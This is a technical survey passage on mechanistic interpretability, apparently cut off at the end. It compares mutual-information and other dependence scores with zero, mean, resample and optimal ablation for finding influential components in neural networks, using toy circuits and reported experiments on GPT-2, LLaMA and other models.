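# Statistical dependence measures and the search for influential components in neural networks

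## Components, dependence and causal effect

A measure of statistical dependence is a number that grows as two or more variables depart from independence. Correlation is the most familiar example. Mutual information is more general and measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers who study the inside of trained neural networks run them on many inputs, record the activity of each internal part, and use these measures to rank the parts by how strongly their activity depends on the correct answer, or to group parts that depend on one another. The parts with high scores become candidates for producing the behaviour. Testing whether they cause it requires an experiment in which researchers change a part, let the rest of the network run, and observe the effect on the output.

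Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes as reverse engineering a network's computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand.

### The parts of a network

In the simplest networks, each layer is a row of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed non-linear function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Large language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe it as a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), to which every layer adds something. Feedforward blocks, which contain neurons like those above, and attention heads both add to this vector. Each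 head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, gathers information from the positions with high weights, and adds the result to the current token's vector. In a mixture-of-experts model, many parallel feedforward blocks, called expert modules, replace the single block, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds both to images of cats and to images of cars. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with others. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity vector x as a weighted sum of learned directions,

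x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

with only a few of the weights z different from zero on any one token. Each direction d is an SAE feature, and its weight z is the activity that researchers record. There are a great many of them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) lists SAEs with about 80,000 features on each of the 64 layers of one 27-billion-parameter model, some five million in all, of which 50 or 100 per layer are active at a time.

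A circuit is a subset of components and the connections between them that together carry out one behaviour. In one well-known circuit, a set of attention heads identifies the indirect object of a clause, so that the model completes "John gave a drink to" with the right name. "Component" can mean anything from a single neuron to a group like this one.

### Changing a component, and what it costs

To ablate a component is to overwrite its activity while everything downstream runs as usual. Zero ablation puts in zeros. Mean ablation puts in the component's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation the value that the component took on some other input. In activation patching the researcher chooses that other input deliberately, so that it differs from the first in the respect under study. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a model that reads "Rome is in". If one feedforward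 block receives its output from a run on "Paris is in", the prediction flips from Italy to France. Write F for some measure of the behaviour, such as the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong answer, x for the prompt and x′ for the contrasting prompt. The effect of component c is then

effect(c) = F(x, with c set to its value on x′) − F(x)

and researchers usually average it over many pairs of prompts. Steering means adding to a component's activity, or fixing it at a chosen level, to push the output in a chosen direction. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) mentions "the Golden Gate Bridge" as a concept for which SAEs have yielded a direction, and notes that such directions can serve for steering.

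Interventions have faults too, because a head's output may never be all zeros in normal use, and later layers may compensate for the loss. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an ablation can establish that a component matters to a behaviour and still leave several possible explanations of what the component does. Even so, researchers judge any score that takes less compute against the measured effect of an intervention.

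Measuring causal effects takes a lot of computation because each component needs a separate pass through the network for each prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the language model Chinchilla 70B for one prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate node. Recording activity takes far less computation because one pass over an input yields the activity of every component. With 1,000 attention heads and 10,000 prompts, recording takes 10,000 passes, while ablating each head separately on every prompt takes ten million. Scoring components from the recordings adds little computation. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) shows that the computation needed to score a neuron grows in proportion to the number of recorded examples.

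Hence the central question. Recording activity is cheap and intervening is dear, so can the first stand in for the second?

Dependence scores have a rival for this job. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient, the rate at which F changes as the component's activity changes:

effect(c) ≈ (activity of c on x′ − activity of c on x) × gradient of F at x

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for all components on a pair of prompts. This is not a dependence score, since it uses the network's derivatives as well as its recorded activity, but it sets the amount of compute that a dependence score has to beat. Kramár and colleagues found that it overlooks important components when an attention weight is saturated, so that a small change has no effect but a large one would, and when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. *Correcting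 Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that the errors follow a pattern. In a demonstration on GPT-2, a small language model, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Corrections learned from exact measurements on a few prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a task of completing factual statements.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes the usual compromise, which is to run an approximation that takes little compute over the whole network, then intervene directly on a short list of components. A dependence score could also be used in the first stage, and it needs neither gradients nor contrasting prompts.

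### Measuring dependence in bits

Let T be a component's activity, sorted into a finite number of bins, and let p(t) be the share of inputs on which it falls into bin t. The entropy of T is

H(T) = − Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

with the sum running over the bins. A neuron that is on for half of the inputs and off for the other half has an entropy of one bit; a neuron that never changes has zero. Entropy alone is a poor guide to importance, because, as Amjad and colleagues note, a neuron can vary a great deal with some property of the input that has no bearing on the task. Mutual information brings in a second variable Y, such as the correct label:

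I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)

Here H(T | Y) is the entropy that T still has, on average, once Y is known. The measure is symmetric, so it is also the reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing T. It is zero only if T and Y are independent.

Amjad and colleagues reduced each neuron's output to a single bit, on or off, with the threshold at zero for ReLU neurons, and then simply counted. Suppose that 100 inputs give these (invented) counts:

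| | Label "yes" | Label "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron on | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Neuron off | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The neuron is on half of the time, so H(T) = 1 bit. Among the "yes" inputs it is on with probability 0.8, which leaves an entropy of −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits. For the "no" inputs the two probabilities are swapped, so the entropy is the same. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. Someone who guessed the label from this neuron would be right 80% of the time, but the neuron supplies only a little over a quarter of the one bit needed to always be right. With 25 inputs in every cell, the mutual information would be zero.

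The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions P and Q over the same bins:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(t) log₂ [p(t) / q(t)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, and it generally changes if P and Q swap places. The mutual information I(T; Y) is an average of such divergences. For each label, it uses the divergence of the distribution of T among inputs with that label from the distribution of T over all inputs, weighted by the label's frequency. Amjad and colleagues also use the largest of these divergences, which they call KL selectivity. The two measures can differ widely. For example, if there are ten equally common classes and a neuron is on for every member of one class and for nothing else, its mutual information with the label is only 0.469 bits, because it doesn't distinguish between the other nine classes, while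 its KL selectivity is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

Correlation would be simpler still, but it measures only the linear part of a relation. For example, one coordinate of an attention head's output might take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, with the label "yes" at both extremes and "no" in the middle. The correlation is zero because high and low values are equally associated with "yes". Yet the coordinate determines the label completely, so the mutual information is 0.918 bits, the whole entropy of the label. Binning can remove this advantage. If the researcher records only whether the coordinate is above zero, the mutual information falls to 0.252 bits. And when two variables have only two values each, zero correlation implies independence, so mutual information detects no dependence that correlation would miss. Mutual information also has no sign, so a neuron that is on exactly when the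 label is "yes" gets the same score as one that is on exactly when the label is "no".

### Dependence on what?

The second variable need not be the correct label. In practice researchers use dependence scores in three ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

Scoring a component against the correct label shows how much information about the answer is available at that point in the network, but not whether later layers use it. Ferrando and colleagues make the same point about probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property from recorded activity. A highly accurate probe is evidence of a correlation, but the model may still not use the information. Hu and colleagues base one of their principles on this distinction between represented and used information.

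A model's output differs from the correct label whenever the model makes a mistake, so a component's dependence on the output can differ from its dependence on the label. Suppose a neuron tracks a balanced yes-or-no label perfectly but the model always answers "yes". The neuron has one bit of mutual information with the label and none with the output, because a constant output has no entropy. A score against the output is therefore closer to the model's behaviour, but it is still observational, since a component can mirror the output without contributing to it.

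Dependence measures can also compare components with each other, without reference to the task. Total correlation measures dependence across a whole group at once, and researchers use such scores to find components that may work as a unit. They can then include a label or output to examine whether the group's members carry the same information about it (redundancy) or provide information only together (synergy).

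### Testing a ranking

Cumulative ablation is the most direct test of a ranking. Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons of small image classifiers by each score, set them to zero one after another, and plotted the classification error against the number removed. They did this once from the bottom of the ranking, once from the top, and in random order for comparison. If the score tracks importance, removing the lowest-ranked neurons first should do less damage than random removal, and removing the highest-ranked first should do more. They removed neurons cumulatively rather than one at a time because their networks had spare capacity, and losing one neuron often changed almost nothing. However, the curve shows only the effect of removing neurons in a given order, not the effect of any individual neuron.

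Where single effects are available, a rank correlation compares the two orders directly. Spearman's coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

for n components without ties, with d the difference between a component's two ranks. If a score orders five components 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their measured effects order them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. The measured effects must themselves be repeatable for this to mean much. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) checks that first: over 144 heads, the ranking by ablation effect on one half of the data agreed with the ranking on held-out data at ρ = 0.974.

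A single coefficient weights all ranks equally, but someone who wants a short list cares mostly about the top. Kramár and colleagues therefore rank candidates by a score that takes little compute, verify them in that order, and count the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Ranking a component too high wastes one verification, but ranking it far too low is worse because it never reaches the list.

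Removing enough of any network will break it, so researchers compare the effect of removing selected components with that of removing random sets of the same size. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) zeroes the top k heads, for every k up to half of the model's heads, and compares each result with five random draws of k other heads. A matched control is stricter because the random set also shares another property with the selected set, most often the layer. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* draws 1,000 random sets and 1,000 matched sets, and finds that the average effect of its five selected heads is clearly larger than that of either kind.

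In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran a small direct test of whether mutual information can substitute for a measure of causal effect. Five language models read a record containing a website's name and IP address and had to copy out one of the two. The researchers used ablation and further checks to select one to nine heads per model from 128 to 1,152 candidates. They then ranked the individual output dimensions of those heads, which they call neurons, by how much zeroing each one lowered the log-probability of the correct answer, and separately by its mutual information (which they call "information gain") with a label that separated these prompts from arithmetic questions. The two rankings put the same dimension first in only one of the five models. In three others, the top dimensions differed but belonged to the same head, though in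 one of those models agreement on the head was guaranteed because only one had survived the selection. In the fifth model, the top dimensions belonged to different heads.

Requiring the two rankings to agree on first place is a strict test, and the same experiment includes a milder one. The researchers trained a detector to recognise retrieval prompts using only the top dimension in the ablation ranking, and compared it with detectors that used randomly chosen dimensions. They scored each detector by AUC, the probability that it rates a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing scores 0.5. In four models, the dimension with the largest effect reached at least 0.969, against averages of 0.65 to 0.75 for the random ones. In the remaining model, it did no better than randomly chosen dimensions. The dimension with the largest effect was therefore usually informative,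 even where it was not the most informative. It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement over first place reflects a real difference between dependence and effect, because each model was run only once and the two rankings had different targets. For example, a dimension that only registers the type of question in the prompt would score well on the label but could be useless for copying out the address.

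## Why dependence and causal effect can disagree

In a circuit of two or three binary units, we can calculate both mutual information and the effect of an ablation exactly, and we know which units the output uses. Four such circuits are enough to show that dependence can occur without a causal effect, and a causal effect without dependence. In each circuit, Y is a label that is equally likely to be yes (1) or no (0). The intact circuit always outputs Y, so a component's mutual information with the output equals its mutual information with Y.

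### Four toy circuits

Suppose two components both equal Y, and the output is on if at least one of them is on (a logical OR). Each component has one bit of mutual information with Y. If a researcher sets one component to zero, the other still turns the output on whenever Y is 1, so accuracy stays at 100%. If the researcher instead resamples that component, it is 1 on half of the inputs regardless of Y. This does no harm when Y is 1, but when Y is 0 it wrongly turns the output on half of the time, so accuracy falls to 75%.

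Suppose A and B are independent fair bits, and Y is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of A, so A has zero bits of mutual information with Y. The same is true of B, although A and B together determine Y. If A is set to zero, the output equals B, which matches the original Y half of the time. *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (Heckel, Schober and Bossert, 2011) uses the same function to separate mutual information from influence, which it defines as the probability that flipping one input flips the output. Each XOR input has an influence of 1, the highest possible value.

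Now suppose a component equals Y, but no later component takes it as an input because the output comes from a different copy of Y. The unused copy has one bit of mutual information with Y, but ablating it in any way leaves the output unchanged.

In the last example, a signal S is 1.5 when Y is 1 and 0.5 when Y is 0, and a unit C is always 1. The output is "yes" if S − C is above zero, so C serves as a threshold. Because C never varies, it has no mutual information with Y. But setting C to zero makes S − C always positive, so the output is always "yes" and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. Setting C to its mean has no effect, because C always equals its mean.

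| Component | Mutual information with Y | Accuracy after zeroing | Accuracy after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two copies of Y joined by OR | 1 bit | 100% | 75% |
| Either of two independent bits whose XOR is Y | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
| Copy of Y that nothing uses | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| Constant unit that serves as a threshold | 0 bits | 50% | 100% |

Zero ablation ranks the components in the opposite order from mutual information. Ablating any component in the table that carries one bit leaves accuracy unchanged, while ablating any that carries zero bits reduces accuracy to chance. The choice of components exaggerates this reversal, because the table omits the signal S and the copy of Y that the output uses. Both carry one bit, and ablating either one reduces accuracy to 50%.

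The causal test can also be at fault. The OR copies carry the answer to the output, and zeroing both leaves accuracy at 50%. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares this situation to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If only one had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Resampling detects the OR copies only because it sometimes switches one on when it should be off. Scores for whole groups distinguish the two pairs. O-information is positive for mainly redundant groups and negative for mainly synergistic ones, and it is +1 bit for the OR copies together with Y and −1 bit for the XOR inputs together with Y.

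### Dependence through a shared input

The unused copy is an instance of a general problem, which follows from three premises about a trained network.

1. With its weights fixed and no random step inside, a network's activity is a function of its input. A neuron computes its output from the layer below, that layer from the one beneath it, and so on down to the input.
2. No neuron takes input from another neuron in its own layer. Overwriting one therefore leaves the others exactly as they were.
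3. Across a set of recordings, then, nothing varies except the input.

Two components of the same layer do not receive each other's output, so they can depend on each other only through the inputs that drive them both. This dependence can be arbitrarily strong even though neither component affects the other. In a transformer, "layer" here must mean either the attention heads of one block or the neurons of one feedforward block, because in the usual design the heads write to the running vector before the neurons receive it. When a model generates text, a sampled word becomes input to the next pass and can carry the effect of one component to another, but this cannot happen within a single pass.

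Such dependence can change with the dataset even when the network's weights stay the same, as an example from Mueller shows. One neuron detects geography terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a component that predicts country names. If half the prompts in a dataset contain both kinds of term and the other half contain neither, the two neurons have one bit of mutual information. In a dataset where all four combinations are equally common, their mutual information is zero.

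A component can affect another in a later layer, but dependence between them doesn't establish that it does, because both are functions of the same input. For the same reason, dependence between a component and the correct label or the network's output doesn't establish an effect. An effect can also exist without dependence, as the XOR inputs and the constant threshold show.

### Sets of components that every path crosses

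One link between information and causal structure does hold without exception. Suppose that every path from the input to the output O passes through some set of components S. The output is then a function of S, no uncertainty about it remains once S is known, and

I(S; O) = H(O) − H(O | S) = H(O)

Examples of such a set are a whole layer of a simple network and the combined running vectors of all tokens between two layers of a transformer. If the network answers "yes" half of the time, each of these sets has exactly one bit of mutual information with the answer, so the score cannot rank one above another. Mueller suggests the running vector as a causal bottleneck of this kind, but adds that such coarse units are hard to interpret.

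Measuring dependence on the correct label instead of the output doesn't help much. By the data processing inequality, no layer can contain more information about the label than the layer before it. Ranking whole layers by this information would therefore always put the earliest layer first or tied for first, and the raw input would rank at least as high.

The equation is more useful in reverse. If a set's mutual information with the output is less than the output's entropy, some path to the output must bypass the set. In the XOR circuit, input A shares zero bits with the output, whose entropy is one bit, so something else must also feed the output, and B does. This inference requires the set's full activity, because binning can lose information. Mutual information equal to the output's entropy doesn't show that every path goes through the set, since the unused copy shares the full one bit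 with the output but lies on no path to it.

### Do trained networks contain such cases?

All four circuits are contrived. The disagreement between dependence and causal effect in them would matter less if trained networks rarely contained similar circuits.

The constant threshold is the easiest to find. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaMA2-7B, a language model, has at most four enormous values among the roughly 40,000 in the hidden state for a short sentence. The largest averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141 across 100 texts, while a typical value is about 0.2. Setting the four to zero at the layer where they first appear cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their means left accuracy at 68.94%, and zeroing the same number of ordinary values did not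 lower it. These results closely match the last row of the table.

Massive activations occur in many models, but zeroing them isn't always harmful. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on more than a dozen models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Zeroing raised perplexity from 5.0 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B, but only from 4.9 to 5.3 in Falcon-2-11B. Replacing the activations with their mean changed almost nothing in either model. The researchers found no clear sign that distinguishes the models harmed by zeroing from the others.

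One explanation for these constants is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no token contains information useful to the head. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and the later survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describe how heads in that case put most of their weight on a few tokens, which contribute nearly the same vector every time. A GPT-2 model trained with an explicit constant in its attention developed no massive activations.

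*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026), a single-author preprint, provides an even closer match to the toy threshold. The component is the average direction of the running vector in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Removing it at layer 10 raised the share of feedforward neurons with an output above 0.5 from about 1% to nearly 10%, while removing an equal amount along a random direction raised it by 0.15 percentage points. This edit might put the network into a state that it never reaches on its own, so Tuomi also fed the model a single token over and over, which shrinks the component without any edit. Neurons at layer 24 went from being active at 9% of positions to 79%. However, the direction is constant only for a given kind of text. It is nearly the same on new prose, somewhat different on computer code, and almost unrelated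 on repeated tokens. A dataset that mixed prose with repeated tokens would therefore give the component a dependence score well above zero.

The score is defensible in these cases if the goal is to explain why the network answers "yes" to one input and "no" to another, because a constant component cannot explain that difference. Ignoring the component is a serious omission, however, if the goal is to find out which parts the network needs.

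It is harder to judge how common redundant copies are. Mueller cites several studies that found redundancy to be common in trained networks, including some that removed many weights with little loss of performance. But he concedes that nobody had yet shown strict overdetermination, where several components are each sufficient for an effect at the same time, in a large language model. Joint causes more often add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. Researchers have, however, observed backup heads, which take over when another head is ablated.

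Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for AND, OR and additive arrangements of connections in GPT-2 small. They compared two interventions on each connection: replacing its normal activity with activity from an altered prompt, and restoring its normal activity while the rest of the network processed the altered prompt. A connection in an OR arrangement has a detectable effect only when restored, one in an AND arrangement only when replaced, and one whose contribution simply adds to others in both cases. On the indirect-object task, the OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups. The additive connections contributed far more to the output. One search method found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds and another found many more additive connections,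 so how common each kind is remains unclear. The experiment did not cover XOR arrangements, so it doesn't show how often they occur.

An exact XOR with exactly fair inputs is surely rare, and even a slight imbalance gives its inputs some mutual information with the output. But the amount can be too small to rank an input highly. If A and B are independently 1 with probability 0.6, A's mutual information with their XOR is 0.028 bits, which would put A near the bottom of most lists. Yet zeroing A leaves the circuit's output correct only when A was already 0, which is 40% of the time.

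A completely unused copy is also unlikely, since few outgoing weights in a trained network are exactly zero. But a weak connection is enough to make the ranking wrong, and so are strong connections that cancel. If A raises B and lowers C by the same large amount, and the output is B + C, then A has a large effect on both but none on the output. Mueller describes an SAE feature in Pythia 70M, a small language model, that helps to continue numbered lists. An earlier analysis had identified this feature but nothing that feeds into it. When he measured effects on the feature's activity instead of on the model's answer, he found a chain of other features leading to it, from detectors of single numbers to detectors of increasing sequences.

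### Conditions for an informative ranking

Heckel and colleagues prove that dependence does imply effect when a function's inputs are independent of one another. If the inputs are also fair and the output is 1 half of the time, the result takes a simple form:

probability that flipping input i flips the output ≥ I(input i; output)

Outside that special case, the inequality needs a correction of less than 0.12 bits and a factor for unevenly distributed inputs. A component with a full bit of dependence would have to flip the output every time. The OR copies and the unused copy are exceptions only because each has a duplicate, so the first assumption a dependence ranking needs is that there is little redundancy.

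It also needs an assumption that rules out XOR. Call a function unate if each input pushes the output in one direction only, whatever the other inputs are. Heckel and colleagues show that for unate functions of independent inputs, mutual information rises with influence. If the inputs are also on equally often, the two rankings agree. For example, let A, B and C be independent fair bits, with the output on if 2A + B + C is at least 3:

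| Input | Mutual information with output | Influence | Accuracy after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.549 bits | 0.75 | 62.5% |
| B or C | 0.049 bits | 0.25 | 87.5% |

The assumption is safe for a single layer of artificial neurons, because a weighted sum with a threshold is always unate, but it can fail across layers. In a small network with inputs A and B, suppose one neuron is on if either input is on, a second is on if both are, and the output is on if the first neuron is on and the second is off. Each step is a weighted sum with a threshold, but the output is the XOR of A and B. The second neuron has 0.311 bits of mutual information with the output, and A has none. Zeroing that neuron nevertheless leaves accuracy at 75%, while zeroing A reduces it to 50%. Comparing scores across layers would therefore rank the less important component higher. Amjad and colleagues advise against such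 comparisons because, in trained image classifiers, scores tended to rise with depth while the damage from ablation shrank.

Conditioning on the other components removes the need for a one-directional effect. For independent inputs, Heckel and colleagues show that an input's influence equals the entropy of the output given all other inputs, divided by the entropy of that input. This conditional entropy is one bit for each XOR input and zero for the unused copy, as it should be. It is also zero for either OR copy, which agrees with the result of zeroing the copy but misses the damage from resampling it. Computing it also requires an estimate for every combination of the other components' values, and 20 binary components already have more than a million combinations.

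Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to defend. Statisticians have studied what happens to rankings without it, though for a model's input variables rather than its internal components. Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, simulated data in which one variable had no effect on the outcome but correlated with another that did. They fitted random forests (averages of many decision trees) and ranked each variable by how much shuffling its values hurt the predictions. Once the correlation reached 0.5, the irrelevant variable ranked too high. A correction designed for correlated variables avoided that error, but at the same correlations it ranked the relevant variable too low. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, argue that no correction can fully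 succeed. If two variables are interchangeable, equally good models trained from different random seeds will rank them in opposite orders, so a complete ranking cannot be both faithful to each model and stable across them. The two OR copies are interchangeable in this way, so any difference between their scores would be noise.

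## How reliable ablation is as a measure of influence

In two of the four toy circuits, a component's measured importance depended on whether the researcher zeroed or resampled it. Trained networks show the same sensitivity. If a dependence score disagrees with an ablation, the ablation may therefore be wrong.

### What the replacement value does

Suppose a network's output is A² + B, where A and B are independent, A is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and B is −5 or 5 with equal probability. Let the damage from an ablation be the average squared difference between the ablated and intact outputs.

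Zeroing A changes A² from 1 or 9 to 0, giving squared differences of 1 and 81, which average 41. Mean ablation sets A to its mean of 2, which fixes A² at 4 and gives squared differences of 9 and 25, which average 17. Resampling takes A from another input. Half of the time the value is the same, and otherwise A² changes by 8, for a squared difference of 64, so the average is 32. Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimizes the average squared difference. Here that constant is √5, which fixes A² at 5 and gives an average of 16.

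| Component | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 17 | 32 | 16 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Zero ablation ranks A above B, while the other three methods rank B above A. Replacing A with any constant does at least 16 units of damage, because the output no longer varies with A. Zeroing A adds 25 more, because it sets A² to 0 and the average of A² is 5. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) similarly splits an attention head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. A dependence score also reflects only variation, so mean ablation matches it more closely.

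Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of what the component conveyed about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which may make later layers treat the input as a different one, or put them in a state that never occurred in training. Resampling can do a lot of spoofing, because it supplies a plausible but wrong value. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson choose the constant

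a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, with the component set to a), M(x))

where M(x) is the model's normal output on input x and L is a measure of the difference between two outputs. They prove that no other replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage. A random replacement does the average of the damage done by the constants it might pick, and an average can't be below the minimum.

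The comparison covered GPT-2 small's attention heads and feedforward blocks on the indirect-object task. The reference was counterfactual ablation, a form of activation patching in which the contrasting prompt differs from the original only in its names.

| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) |
|---|---|---|
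| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, replacing its output with a better constant than zero would have avoided about nine tenths of the damage. Zero ablation is therefore a poor measure of how much information a component supplies. It is still the right measure of the effect of removing the component, including any constant part of its output.

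Optimal ablation requires an optimisation to find a* for every component, and the result may be a value that the component never takes in normal use. Like zero ablation, it assigns no effect to either copy in the OR circuit. It measures how well the network could do without the component, so it understates the component's contribution when a backup exists.

### How much the choice matters in trained models

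The gap between zero and mean ablation depends on how far a model's average activity is from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on units selected for their response to grammatical contrasts. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activity was close to zero, the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activity often differs clearly from zero. Of these models, the choice of method matters most for GPT-2, which is used in much of the work on circuits.

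Large effects tend to remain large when the ablation method changes. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6% when their outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with means. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6%. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divides GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and finds that the first feedforward block ranks highest for factual recall whether its output is replaced with zero, its mean or a value from another input, although the effect sizes differ.

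In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found that resampling neurons' values reduced accuracy much more than replacing them with zeros or means. They ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, which normally predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 48% with zeros and 50% with means, but to between 18% and 27% with resampled values. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so much of the extra damage probably occurred because these inputs were unlike the test text. Resampling from prompts similar to the test text would be a milder test.

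### Intervening at the wrong point

An intervention can also fail to isolate the component it targets. Each attention head in a layer produces a short vector. The layer joins these vectors end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes the heads before their sum enters the running vector. Suppose two heads produce one number each, a and b, and the projection returns a + b and a − b. Ablating the first head means setting a to zero before the projection, which gives b and −b. Zeroing the first number after the projection instead gives 0 and a − b, so the first head still affects the output and the second loses half of its contribution.

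Juli Huang found this error in existing code and measured its consequences in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*. In a copying task, GPT-2 small was given four words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell, once with the hook (the code that overwrites activity) wrongly placed after the projection and once with it correctly placed before. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. A dependence score tested against the faulty version would have looked worthless even if it identified the influential heads accurately.

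With the correct hook, the two halves of the data gave nearly the same ranking of heads (ρ = 0.974). The five heads that ranked highest on the first 100 examples had an average effect of 0.412 nats on the 100 held-out examples, enough to cut the probability of the right word by about a third. Random sets of five heads averaged 0.029 nats, and sets matched by layer averaged 0.051. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind reached 0.412. These are averages of single-head effects, so they don't show the effect of ablating all five heads together.

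Huang measured effects in log-probability because accuracy would have hidden many of them. The model got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so a head could lower the model's confidence considerably without changing an answer. On simple additions, the comparison task, the model got none right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy.

The comparison with addition tested whether the heads matter for copying in particular. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139 nats, but 7.8% of random sets of heads would be expected to show a difference at least as large. In a larger run with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and the share of random sets expected to match it rose to 27.4%. The selected heads passed this test in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small itself, the evidence supports an effect on copying but doesn't show that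 the effect is specific to copying.

### What to compare an effect with

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the grammatical units reduced performance by 7.88% on average, while mean ablation of random units reduced it by 5.82%. The first figure alone would greatly overstate the influence of the grammatical units.

A control ablation must also remove as much as the ablation being tested. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports an experiment comparing ablation of a concept's direction at an average of 2.57 selected layers with ablation at a single control layer. The selected layers had an advantage of 41.9 percentage points. When the experiment used one control layer for each selected layer, the advantage fell to a few points at most, and there was none across the full set of models and concepts.

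The number of control draws matters because the whole model depends on some components. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), one random removal of six layers from a small Qwen model included the first layer, and perplexity rose to 204,370. Removals that kept that layer averaged a perplexity of 350. With only five draws, the control average depends mostly on whether one of them includes such a layer. Matching by layer and reporting the spread of the draws both reduce the problem.

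Sets of components matched by number and layer can still differ in how strongly they write to the running vector. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) therefore matches the size of the change itself and estimates how much of the effect any equally large disturbance at the same place would produce.

Comparison with even a well-matched random set cannot show that a component is specific to a task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, zeroed them, and measured accuracy on held-out examples. For most tasks, zeroing the circuit reduced accuracy more than zeroing a random set with the same number of heads and feedforward blocks. But zeroing another task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much, because the circuits shared many feedforward blocks. The difference was 0.7 percentage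 points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, though few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

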